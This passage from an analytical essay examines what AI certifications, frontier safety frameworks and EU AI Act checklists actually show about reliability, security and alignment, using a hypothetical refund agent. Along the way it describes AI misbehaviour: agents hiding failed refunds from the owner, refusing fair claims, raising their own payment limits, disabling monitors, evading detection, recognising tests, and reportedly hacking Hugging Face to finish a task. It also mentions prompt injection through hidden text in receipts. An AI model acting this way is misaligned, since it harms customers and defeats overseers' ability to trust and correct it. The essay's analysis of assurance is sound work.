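For the refund agent, the auditor might find a record that the supplier tested it on 1,000 claims and that a manager read the results and approved the release. The auditor confirms that these steps took place but doesn't repeat the test.

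The certificate is therefore evidence about the supplier and only indirectly about the agent's reliability, security or alignment. A supplier could follow every procedure and still release an agent that refuses fair claims, as is also true under the EU's quality-management standard, EN 18286. The certificate has some value, however, because a supplier that doesn't review models before release is more likely to miss a fault of any kind.

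### SOC 2: controls over data and services

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over its services and the data they hold. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses which of the others to add. A Type I report concerns the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over several months.

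Suppose the supplier promises to close the accounts of departing employees within a day. If 60 people left during the period, the auditor might choose 25 of them and compare the dates they left with the dates their accounts closed. If one account stayed open for a week, the auditor would record an exception. The shop's owner would learn about it from the report, but not from a SOC 2 logo on the supplier's website.

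A SOC 2 report is direct evidence of security, which matters to customers whose addresses the supplier stores. But a standard SOC 2 audit covers the systems around a model, and the auditor doesn't test what the model pays when given malicious receipts.

Processing integrity, one of the optional categories, comes closest to reliability. It concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. An auditor might check that staff compare approved refunds with the payments that left the account. This control would quickly have exposed the agent that hid 400 failed refunds from the shop's owner. It would not expose an agent that refuses fair claims, because the comparison covers only approved refunds.

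### AIUC-1: tests of an agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. The certificate covers a product, so the audit firm Sensiba begins by defining which agent it will assess. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a support service, lists 51 requirements in the standard. Auditors review the supplier's operational controls once a year and require technical tests at least every three months. The standard has 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones, so one certified supplier could have twice as many in place as another.

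These tests do cover behaviour. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the security part includes adversarial testing and safeguards against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The reliability part tests for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and for unauthorised tool calls, in which an agent uses software without permission. The safety part involves outside testing and human review of harmful output.

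A test with hidden text in receipts is more useful to the shop's owner than any number of certified procedures. *AIUC-1 Certification*, from Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, also argues for testing, because such agents read customer data and trigger actions as well as answer questions. Test results can go out of date, though. If the supplier replaced the underlying model the day after a quarterly test, the new model might run untested for almost three months.

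The check on unauthorised tool calls comes closest to testing alignment. It could catch an agent that raises its own payment limit to clear a backlog. Classing this as a reliability problem is questionable, because the cause could be a malfunction, a hidden instruction or a wrong objective, and each needs a different fix. The check could miss an agent that refuses fair claims, because it can do so without calling a forbidden tool. A tester who suspected this problem could add fair claims to the test, but none of the areas in the Alliance's description specifically calls for that.

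### What companies claim for their certificates

Anthropic (2025) called its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate "independent validation that we have implemented a comprehensive framework" for managing the risks of its AI. Apart from the word "comprehensive", this is close to what the auditors checked. The company also listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's key elements. This phrase describes procedures in context, but on its own it would be a claim about alignment, which an audit of management can't support.

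Salesforce goes a little further in announcing the same certificate for its AI agent platform Agentforce and two other products. It says auditors "validated" how it builds its AI, and tells customers that its practices "meet rigorous global benchmarks". In AI, a benchmark usually means a test of what a model can do, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no score for a model to reach. Salesforce also calls the certificate an "accreditation", which properly means the approval of certifiers.

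The clearest overstatement comes from a press release by Automation Anywhere (2025), which sells software that automates office work. Its headline calls ISO/IEC 42001 the "Standard for AI Governance and Security", but its first sentence accurately calls it a standard for "responsible AI governance". An organisation has to consider security when it manages AI, but the auditors don't try to break into its products. A customer who wanted evidence that the products resist attack would need a penetration test, in which hired hackers try to break in.

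BSI, the British standards and certification body, offers certification for AIUC-1, which includes tests. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says the certificate helps companies show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". What counts as "enough" depends on the deployment. An agent that makes one mistake in 200 may be fine for suggesting products but unacceptable for paying refunds. The claim also depends on adversarial tests outside BSI's audit, which the same page describes as covering policies, processes and controls.

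Some companies claim no more for their audits than the audits show. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, cites SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification only as checks on "security controls", not as evidence about its models' objectives. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic specifies that this review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Few companies describe the limits of an audit so plainly, though most announcements of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could include the same caveat.

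### Security guides that cover more than security

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its lists of software vulnerabilities, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. Most entries in the 2025 edition are security problems, such as prompt injection, poisoned data and leaks of sensitive information. But the list also includes "Misinformation", meaning false output that people rely on, which is a reliability failure unless someone caused it deliberately.

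The list also includes "excessive agency", in which an agent does damage because it has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. OWASP counts this as a risk whatever made the model go wrong. The remedy is to remove powers the agent doesn't need. Like insider controls, this limits the damage an agent can do but can't stop it from misusing the powers its job requires, such as a refund agent's power to refuse claims. A supplier could deal with all ten risks and still have no evidence about whose claims its agent refuses.

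The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, called its main AI programme the AI Safety Initiative, although the programme's first focus was security. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies the initiative by its content, mentioning it in an appendix about security controls as a possible source of "AI-specific security standards". A supplier who listed the initiative under "safety" because of its name would mislead buyers about what it covers.

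The Cloud Security Alliance also runs a public registry called STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk). The Alliance's *Listings for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) includes the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The entry correctly describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for management systems, so readers could mistake the certificate for evidence that Anthropic's models are secure only because it appears in a security registry.

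### Weight theft, misuse and misalignment in frontier frameworks

A frontier safety framework concerns disasters that a model might cause or make easier. These could happen if someone steals the model's weights, a user misuses the model, or the model pursues an objective nobody intended.

| Framework | Weight theft | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | No threshold of its own; one of two routes to misuse | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | Its own threshold, based on a model's abilities, its access and how far people rely on it |
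| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | No threshold of its own; security controls apply once a model reaches "High" capability | Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks | No tracked category, but a separate list of safeguards |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | A separate section, without risk tiers | Tiers for cyberattacks and for weapons of mass destruction | One possible cause of loss of control, which has three tiers |
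| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, third version | Recommended security levels, linked to thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Separate, exploratory levels |

It makes sense that weight theft has no threshold of its own, because stolen weights are only as dangerous as the model they belong to. If a model could help make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that its developer argue that the model won't make users much more likely to cause a catastrophe, either through the company's products or "via theft of model weights". A developer can't make that argument if the product is easy to jailbreak, even if the weights are well guarded.

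Anthropic's threshold for misalignment applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. A model can cross this threshold without showing any inclination to sabotage. For such models, Anthropic recommends several kinds of evidence, including limits on the model's abilities, monitoring, and evidence that it lacks "the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". Models E and F, which were equally able to disable a monitoring program, would both cross the threshold, but the evidence for F would be weaker because it sometimes disabled the program.

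This is clearer than the company's earlier policy. Under that policy, Anthropic (2026) explained in February, it had to make a detailed case about misalignment only once a model passed a threshold for automating AI research. It had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not pass the threshold, but said that this conclusion was increasingly difficult to reach with confidence and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

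Anthropic's policy is better at distinguishing the properties than at binding the company. The detailed arguments are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them if its competitors don't. It plans more firmly to issue regular reports on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. The company expects to meet the stricter recommended standard too, but "cannot make guarantees" about technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. It also says it will comply with laws such as California's SB 53 through separate documents, so the state's requirement to follow a published framework may not cover every promise in this policy.

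OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives separate lists of safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models, and a further list of security controls. The evidence for the two kinds of safeguards also differs. To show that users can't extract dangerous help, OpenAI might use jailbreak tests and public rewards for people who find weaknesses. To show that a model has good values, it would look for harmful actions and deception in test environments, and for signs of trouble in past use. OpenAI wants a model to apply human values consistently "in novel settings". Novel settings matter because a wrong goal may be visible only there, as it was when the CoinRun agent played unfamiliar levels.

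However, a developer can satisfy OpenAI's list of claims for misaligned models without showing that the model is aligned. OpenAI requires "one or more" of the five claims for each way that severe harm could happen, such as that the model can't act alone or has no access to anything it could damage. These claims are evidence of control: they are good reasons to think that a misaligned model won't cause a disaster, and they may be easier to check than its values. If OpenAI announced that its misalignment safeguards were sufficient, nobody could infer that the model had the right objectives.

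The rules on when these safeguards apply are weaker. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, welcomes the attention to misalignment inside the company but calls the proposed safeguards inadequate and notes that only the cyber category triggers them. OpenAI's stated reason for the link to hacking is that a skilled and independent model might break out of its sandbox or disable its monitors. The framework also lists a misalignment report for any model with High capability in a tracked category, as a "potential response" to models that can act alone for long periods. Since that report is not a firm requirement, the critique is still right that only the cyber category triggers required safeguards.

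OpenAI's framework rates a model High for AI self-improvement if its effect on the company's work is like giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. At this level, the framework requires security controls meant to protect the model from outsiders and disloyal employees. But the model could also weaken safety research by writing tests that miss faults, and securing its weights would not prevent that.

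OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* does have tiers for loss of control, though it describes them as mostly exploratory. They depend on what a model can do, including whether it can "reliably evade detection". Greater reliability, usually a good sign, therefore puts a model in a higher risk tier, because a model that deceives its monitors every time is harder to catch than one that succeeds on one attempt in ten. None of the four frameworks has a threshold for a model that is merely unreliable. That is reasonable in documents about disasters, but it means they can't replace ordinary reliability tests.

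Google DeepMind also treats misalignment separately. Its framework covers the risk that models might "interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut down their operations", as quoted in Winsome Marketing's *New AI Safety Framework Addresses Manipulation and Misalignment*, which wrongly credits the framework to OpenAI. DeepMind's levels depend on whether a model understands its situation and can act stealthily enough to undermine human control. Like OpenAI's tiers, they measure a model's ability to escape oversight, not its inclination to.

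### Evidence about particular models

A framework is a plan, so readers have to check what a developer publishes about its models to learn whether it has separate evidence for each risk. Developers describe each major model in a system card. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a risk report that covers several models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives misalignment its own chapter. Anthropic makes eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The evidence for the last claim includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, and a direct assessment of the models. None of this depends on how well the company protects its weights or prevents jailbreaks.

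The report also treats "deliberately engineered misalignment", which poisoned training data can cause, as a separate claim. The chapter presents weight security as one way to block a model that tries to escape, so it correctly uses security evidence to support a claim about containment.

Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The same chapter includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. A capable model may find real errors, but its approval is weak evidence that models like it are aligned. In its policy, Anthropic similarly warns that more advanced models might manipulate the evidence if they do much of the research behind a risk assessment.

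Anthropic also keeps its work against misuse separate from its work on alignment. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company completed its goal of building an automated system for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic compared the system with outside hackers who had tried to get past its safeguards against biological weapons between April and September. Success in that comparison shows the company has become better at finding one kind of weakness. Anthropic doesn't present it as progress on alignment.

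OpenAI has had to apply its framework to a model that reached the highest threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework* as its Astra model approached the "Critical" level for hacking. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI would halt development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards, though it also expected to update the framework again before any model got there. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance.

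OpenAI discusses "robustness against cyber abuse" in one part of that announcement and "alignment & monitoring" in another. Separating abuse from alignment is useful, because a model that always refuses to help criminals might still hack a company to finish a task, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Grouping alignment with monitoring is less helpful, because a company can monitor a model closely when it doubts that the model is aligned. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, which suggests a serious effort to catch bad behaviour.

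Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation for the company's most advanced training runs, with a separate part for investigations of misalignment incidents. A safety case is an organised argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and OpenAI admits that matching their rigour will be hard. The format could still discourage the use of evidence about one property to support claims about another, because an author who cited a SOC 2 report to support a claim about a model's objectives would have to explain the connection.

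Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) says the pause is meant to let "safety and security measures" catch up with development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, says these measures must both prevent misuse and keep models under control. Preventing misuse depends on a model's safeguards and how developers test them, while keeping control depends on careful training, seeing what the model is doing, and developers' willingness to hold it back. Better jailbreak defences alone would therefore be a poor reason to end the pause.

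## Is compliance with one property mistaken for another?

A shop owner could come to believe that her refund agent has the right objective even though nobody tested for it. It would take three steps:

1. A test shows one property. For example, hired hackers fail to break into the agent.
2. A document sums up the result with a broader word, such as "trustworthy" or "safe".
3. A reader takes that word to cover what the agent is trying to do.

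This confusion can happen without anyone lying. The hackers did fail, the supplier may define "trustworthy" carefully on another page, and the reader may use the word as most people do. The second step is easy to document, since some announcements of certificates claim more than the auditors checked. The third step, how readers interpret the word, is much harder to observe.

### When a pass counts as evidence

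A test result is evidence for alignment only if aligned agents are more likely to produce it than misaligned ones. The rule for updating the odds is:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned agents ÷ pass rate of misaligned agents)

Suppose the owner can choose from 100 agents, 80 aligned with her refund policy and 20 not. The odds that an agent picked at random is aligned are 4 to 1. If 90% of each group would pass a penetration test, 72 aligned agents and 18 misaligned ones pass, so the odds among those that passed are still 4 to 1. Passing is evidence that an agent can resist attackers, but an agent that passed is no more likely to follow her refund policy than one picked at random.

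Now suppose she gives each agent a batch of fair claims from customers who seldom complain. Of the aligned agents, 90% pass, and the rest fail because they misread dates. Only 15% of the misaligned agents pass. Since 72 aligned agents and 3 misaligned ones pass, the chance that a passing agent is aligned rises from 80% to 96%. Eight aligned agents and 17 misaligned ones fail, so a failing agent has only a 32% chance of being aligned.

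If aligned and misaligned agents pass penetration tests at the same rate, running more of these tests would leave the chance of alignment at 80%. A test that does distinguish them can become less informative if misaligned agents recognise it. If half of the misaligned agents recognised the batch of claims as a test and behaved like aligned agents during it, 52.5% of misaligned agents would pass, and a pass would raise the chance of alignment only to about 87%.

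Security evidence can bear on alignment. Poisoned training data can give a model the wrong objective, and a supplier that is careless about intruders may be careless about training too. But the evidence may be weak. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of being aligned, and that 90% of aligned agents and 80% of misaligned ones pass the penetration test. A pass would raise the chance that the agent is aligned to only about 82%. A buyer who sees only the word "trustworthy" can't tell whether the test used raised that chance by two percentage points or sixteen.

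### Benchmarks that reward ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined tests that researchers already called safety benchmarks. They gave each of a large set of language models a single score for general ability, based on standard tests of skills such as knowledge and reasoning, and found that results on many of the safety benchmarks closely followed that score. A developer could therefore "safetywash" by training a more capable model and announcing its better benchmark results as progress on safety, without having done any safety work.

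The odds rule explains why such a benchmark provides little evidence about a model's objectives. A model that knows more will answer more exam questions about ethics correctly, however it behaves when it isn't being tested. A benchmark that correlates with ability can still be useful. An agent that gets better at reading dates, for example, will pay fewer wrong refunds, which benefits its customers.

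The correlations cover models from 2024 and earlier, and some later tests are less open to this criticism. The agent-reliability researchers chose measures independent of accuracy. In the blackmail scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, both leading models, behaved in almost opposite ways, which would be odd if the scenario measured only ability.

### Two schemes for assessing compliance with the AI Act

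Companies that must comply with the EU AI Act need more concrete guidance than its articles provide, and researchers have begun to publish checklists. These show what an assessor would ask for, so they are a good place to check whether compliance with one property is mistaken for compliance with another.

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, divide the requirements for high-risk systems into 48 smaller ones and match these with 66 activities for checking them. They classify 53 of the activities as controls, which concern procedures, documents and safeguards, and 13 as tests, which measure something. A completed assessment would therefore contain far more evidence about how the provider works than about how the system behaves.

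One paper places Article 15 under "Technical Robustness and Safety", the combined heading from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. It lists seven activities there, including stress tests, a way to hand control to a person, and a check that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Only one, red teaming, is about attackers. An assessor can still tell the activities apart because each has its own line, unless a summary merges them into one mark.

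None of the 66 activities tests which objective a system pursues. The two activities under "Ethical Alignment" check whether the system's design respects fundamental rights and whether the organisation has an independent ethics committee or officer. Another activity records the system's intended purpose. The shop could appoint an ethics officer, record that its recruitment agent is meant to find good staff, and still use an agent that rejects everyone with a career gap. A separate test compares results across protected groups. It might well catch that agent if most of the rejected applicants were women, but it would be unlikely to catch an agent that preferred long applications.

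The scheme's worked example is a system that the truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. Under "Robustness to Attacks", the example lists the team's tests of the detector against synthetic attacks. For most systems, such tests would be clear evidence of security. But this system's job is to recognise attacks, so the tests could measure its accuracy, its resistance to someone trying to fool it, or both. To tell which, a reader would have to look at how the team designed the attacks.

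The other scheme fits the shop's recruitment agent almost exactly. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, which lists the technical documents a provider must prepare, into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The researchers developed these with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They assume that the provider uses another company's language model to read and score CVs, without training it further.

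This scheme does cover objectives. Annex IV requires the provider to document what the system "is designed to optimise for". In answering the corresponding questions, the provider states the target objective, how it computes it and why it chose it, along with the business goals the system serves, such as lower costs or faster hiring. It also explains how it made sure that the labels in its test data represent the system's intended purpose. For that answer, the shop would have to explain why staying for two years should count as doing the job well. Answering these questions could expose a badly stated objective.

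The questions are about the provider's choices, so they are less likely to expose an agent that follows a different rule from the one its provider stated. None of the 488 questions specifically calls for a test of which objective the system actually pursues. Some would address this indirectly, including two that mention employment gaps as a possible stand-in for a protected characteristic, which is what the shop overlooked. Punzi and colleagues also suggest ablation tests, in which the provider removes one item from a CV and measures how the score changes. Aligned and misaligned recruitment agents would probably pass such a test at very different rates. However, the ablation test is only one example of acceptable evidence for a question about the provider's assumptions, and a provider could submit its prompt templates instead.

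The questions on Article 15 separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity well, and cover a separate threshold for each. One question covers hidden white text in CVs. The categories overlap slightly, because two questions about tampering, one with new data and one with the model, appear under robustness. They are there because they concern systems that keep learning after release.

A bigger difficulty is that the shop may not know the answers. Under the Act, the developer of a general-purpose model owes the companies that build on it only fairly high-level documentation. Fuller information, including the reasons for key design choices, goes to the AI Office and national authorities. Punzi and colleagues argue that this leaves providers legally responsible for a system they can't fully examine. Even if the checklist keeps the properties separate, a shop that can't find out what the developer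 trained the model to do still has to enter an answer, and it could submit a security certificate instead.

Neither scheme tells an assessor to accept proof of one property as proof of another. The risk of confusing them comes afterwards, when somebody tells a person who has not read the items that the agent "passed all 94 items".

### How buyers and officials read the documents

There is little direct evidence about what such readers conclude from these schemes and certificates. Most of the literature consists of arguments about what the documents mean. Punzi and colleagues list user studies of their checklist as future work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda led by the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND, proposes large surveys of how researchers, policymakers and practitioners use the main terms. It also proposes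 experiments to test whether clearer definitions improve understanding.

There is some indirect evidence that compliance with one property is mistaken for another. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them. Organisations without such a process probably rely on what suppliers tell them, which makes misunderstanding more likely but doesn't show that they misread suppliers' documents. NIST's warning that a highly secure system can be unfair is also weak evidence, since it suggests that the agency expected some readers to assume otherwise.

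Researchers could test this cheaply by giving 200 purchasing managers the same penetration-test report. The cover page would describe the agent as having "resisted these attacks" in half the copies and as "trustworthy" in the other half. The researchers would then ask whether the agent can be relied on to pay fair claims, and allow "can't tell" as an answer. If 15 of the 100 managers in the first group said yes and 45 of the 100 in the second did, the word "trustworthy" would have led about 30 in every 100 to a conclusion the test doesn't support, in addition to the 15 who would have reached it anyway. Until somebody runs a study like this, the claim that readers make the third step is plausible but unproven.

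### What the confusion costs

Critics attribute several kinds of harm to confusion between these properties. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Claimed cost | Strongest evidence | Shown or argued? |
|---|---|---|
| Untested risks | A standard jailbreak test gave no strong sign of trouble in a model with emergent misalignment | Shown in the laboratory; argued for buyers and regulators |
| Misfiled incidents | The EU Code of Practice would treat a model's escape as a cybersecurity breach | Argued from the wording |
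| Wrong expertise | A Senate briefing on the dangers of AI reportedly included no cybersecurity specialists | One reported case; its effect on policy is argued |
| Misdirected funds | Kapoor and Narayanan think extra money would do more good in control research than in alignment research | Argued, and disputed |
| False assurance in defence | Military officials could read borrowed safety terms in their stricter, older sense | Argued |

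The laboratory result is the most solid evidence, but it shows only that a test for one problem can miss another. Showing that confused language caused harm would require a case in which a company skipped the right test because of a misused term, and no documented case establishes this. Incidents are hard to study because the reports are mostly confidential. People who think funding is misdirected disagree about which spending is wrong, so clearer terms might clarify their disagreement without settling it.

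*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) applies Khlaaf's earlier warning about borrowed terms to military systems, and calls the problem "safety revisionism". Duty holders, the people responsible for managing a defence system's risks, may make the same three-step inference: they see a familiar term, assume that the system complies with familiar standards, and approve it even though it has only "a veneer of safety".

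The older meaning of "safe" is often quantified. Engineers use safety integrity levels to specify how often a protective function may fail when it is needed: between once in 10 times and once in 100 at level 1, and between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 at level 3. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with AI companies' claims that a model will not try to "undermine" safety measures or cause a "catastrophe", which lack precise definitions and a failure rate. They want elected bodies and the public to help decide how much risk is acceptable, as happened with nuclear power, before engineers try to show that a system meets the limit.

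The paper does not document an official whom the new vocabulary misled. It shows that the US Defense Department's Task Force Lima, which studied military uses of generative AI, chose to evaluate models' general capabilities instead of building on traditional safety methods. This is evidence of which tests officials preferred, but their reasons may have had nothing to do with terminology. The paper also quotes an official who seems not to have been misled. Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. The paper also cites reports that Israeli forces used language models to translate intercepted Arabic, a language in which such models are known to be less accurate. If the reports are right, unreliable systems contributed to grave decisions, but the reports don't show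 that a safety label persuaded anyone to approve those systems.

They point out that the mistake can also run in the opposite direction. A reader who takes "safe" to mean "aligned" could forget to ask whether a system works. They argue that politicians find "AI safety" easier to dismiss because the term has become associated with alignment and speculative dangers. Their example is a speech in which Vice President J. D. Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future and that building would, starting with "reliable power plants". Traditional safety engineering was meant to ensure that kind of reliability.

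### Objections to separating the properties

Broad words are politically useful because a civil-rights group, a security company and an alignment researcher can all support a bill for "trustworthy AI", even though they might never agree on a list of tests. Gekker and colleagues add that some quarrels over terms reflect real differences of opinion, and that standardising too early can suppress useful ways of thinking. These are good reasons to use broad words in a law's title or statement of purpose, but poor reasons to use them in the clause that creates a duty, because somebody then has to choose a test. If the bill's supporters expected different tests, vague wording only postpones their argument until after the vote, when a standards committee or a supplier may settle it without them.

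Nobody can yet audit alignment the way an accountant audits a company's controls, but the odds rule requires only a test that misaligned systems fail more often than aligned ones. Such tests are easy to devise for a refund agent. They are much weaker for a model that might secretly sabotage its developer's research, and honest evaluators might have to report that the model appeared to recognize it was being tested. Even "not tested" is useful to a buyer, because it keeps them from mistaking a penetration report for evidence of alignment. The lack of a reliable audit does count heavily against certifying models as "aligned", which for now would be another broad label with too little evidence behind it.

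Some security specialists would reply that reliability and security have to come first. They are right in an important sense, because an agent with excellent aims is no use to customers once a fraudster controls it. If 90% of both the aligned and the misaligned agents in the earlier group of 100 are secure, 72 are both aligned and secure. An agent chosen at random therefore has a 72% chance of treating customers fairly and resisting attack. If it passes a perfect security test, that chance rises to 80%. The test is well worth having, but the chance that the agent is aligned was 80% before the test and is still 80% after it, and no further work on security will remove the other 20%. Security being a prerequisite is a reason to test it first, but alignment still has to be tested too.

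### Would a shared taxonomy help?

The most common proposal is to agree on definitions. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts in AI, security and policy to help rank possible projects in AI security. One project was a standard taxonomy that would clarify how security relates to safety, trustworthiness, control, alignment, robustness and reliability. It ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness and was not in the top ten for importance.

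The method makes this ranking fragile. Experts at a workshop rated each project's importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts for ten times as much as a 4. They then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

The taxonomy's average importance was 15.2, compared with 46.89 for the top project, a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. The published average and spreads fit ten ratings: one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. If the person who gave the 5 had given a 4, the average would have been 6.2, and the taxonomy would not have been among the ten highest scores for cost-effectiveness. The result is best read as a judgement that clearer terms are cheap and moderately useful.

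Several of the researchers work for companies that sell security testing or agent-monitoring tools, and they disclose that some recommendations could benefit those companies. They don't list the taxonomy among those recommendations. The conflict of interest matters more for the projects the taxonomy competed against, such as red-teaming standards.

The agenda also shows how hard the job would be. Its definition of AI security includes protecting model weights, measuring whether models make cyberattacks easier, using AI for defence, and containing AI agents that may be malicious. One field can reasonably work on all of these, but a supplier that succeeded at just one could truthfully say it had done well on "AI security". Gekker and colleagues seem aware of the problem, and suggest a glossary that records competing definitions side by side and a review of unclear terms in laws such as the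 EU AI Act.

A glossary would help people who draft clauses and buyers who read them closely. The shop's owner could look up "secure" and see that it doesn't cover objectives. But a glossary would do little for someone who sees only a logo, and it can't replace a test that nobody has run.

### Assurance cases with separate claims

An assurance case goes further, because it connects each claim to its evidence. It has the same format as a safety case but can be used to argue for any stated property. Khlaaf and Myers West accept such wider uses, but object to calling the result a safety case when it lacks the agreed risk limits and specific setting that engineers expect. For the refund agent, an assurance case with separate claims about reliability, security, safety and alignment would meet at least part of that objection, since each claim would concern one agent doing one job in one shop.

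A supplier that used the penetration report to support a claim about the agent's aims would have to explain how the report supports it, as in OpenAI's proposed safety cases. A reviewer could then apply the odds rule by asking whether an agent with the wrong aim would have been any less likely to pass the penetration test.

Good assurance cases also include "defeaters", statements that would undermine a claim if true. One defeater for the alignment claim is that the agent recognised the test, which the supplier could address by mixing the test claims with live ones. Another is that the agent refuses fair claims from some group that nobody thought to check. The supplier can make this less likely but never rule it out.

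An assurance case takes skilled work, so a small shop could not commission one for every tool it buys. Whoever writes the case also chooses its claims, so a supplier with no evidence about a tool's objectives might leave out any claim about them. A contract can prevent this by specifying the required claims in advance.

### Rewriting a clause for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's draft contract contains this sentence: "The supplier shall provide a trustworthy, robust and secure agent, and shall hold independent certification as evidence." A supplier with a management-system certificate and a good penetration test could claim to comply. The owner could replace the sentence with five:

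1. **Reliability.** The agent shall decide 99% of claims within two minutes and, when the shop submits the same 500 claims five times, shall give the same decision every time on at least 490 of them.
2. **Security.** Testers whom the shop chooses shall spend ten working days trying to obtain payments or customer data, including by hiding text in receipts, and the supplier shall fix every weakness they find before release.
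3. **Safety.** A member of staff shall review every refusal of more than £200 before the agent sends it.
4. **Alignment.** The agent shall apply the shop's published refund policy to all customers alike, and shall decide at least 196 claims correctly, to the penny, in each of three groups of 200: fair claims from customers who often complain, fair claims from customers who seldom complain, and unfair claims.
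5. **Evidence.** A result under one heading shall not count towards another, the supplier shall mark as "not tested" anything that nobody has tested, and the supplier shall repeat every test when it changes the underlying model.

The thresholds are examples, but the structure of the tests matters. The agent that pays £48 when it should pay £50 could pass the first test but would fail the fourth. The same is true of an agent that refused every claim or approved every claim. An agent that wrongly refused one in twenty fair claims from customers who seldom complain would have less than a 3% chance of getting at least 196 right in that group.

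The shop would do best to mix the 600 claims from its own records with new ones so that the agent is less likely to notice a test, and to do so without releasing the payments. The fourth sentence also specifies whose intentions count by referring to the shop's published policy.
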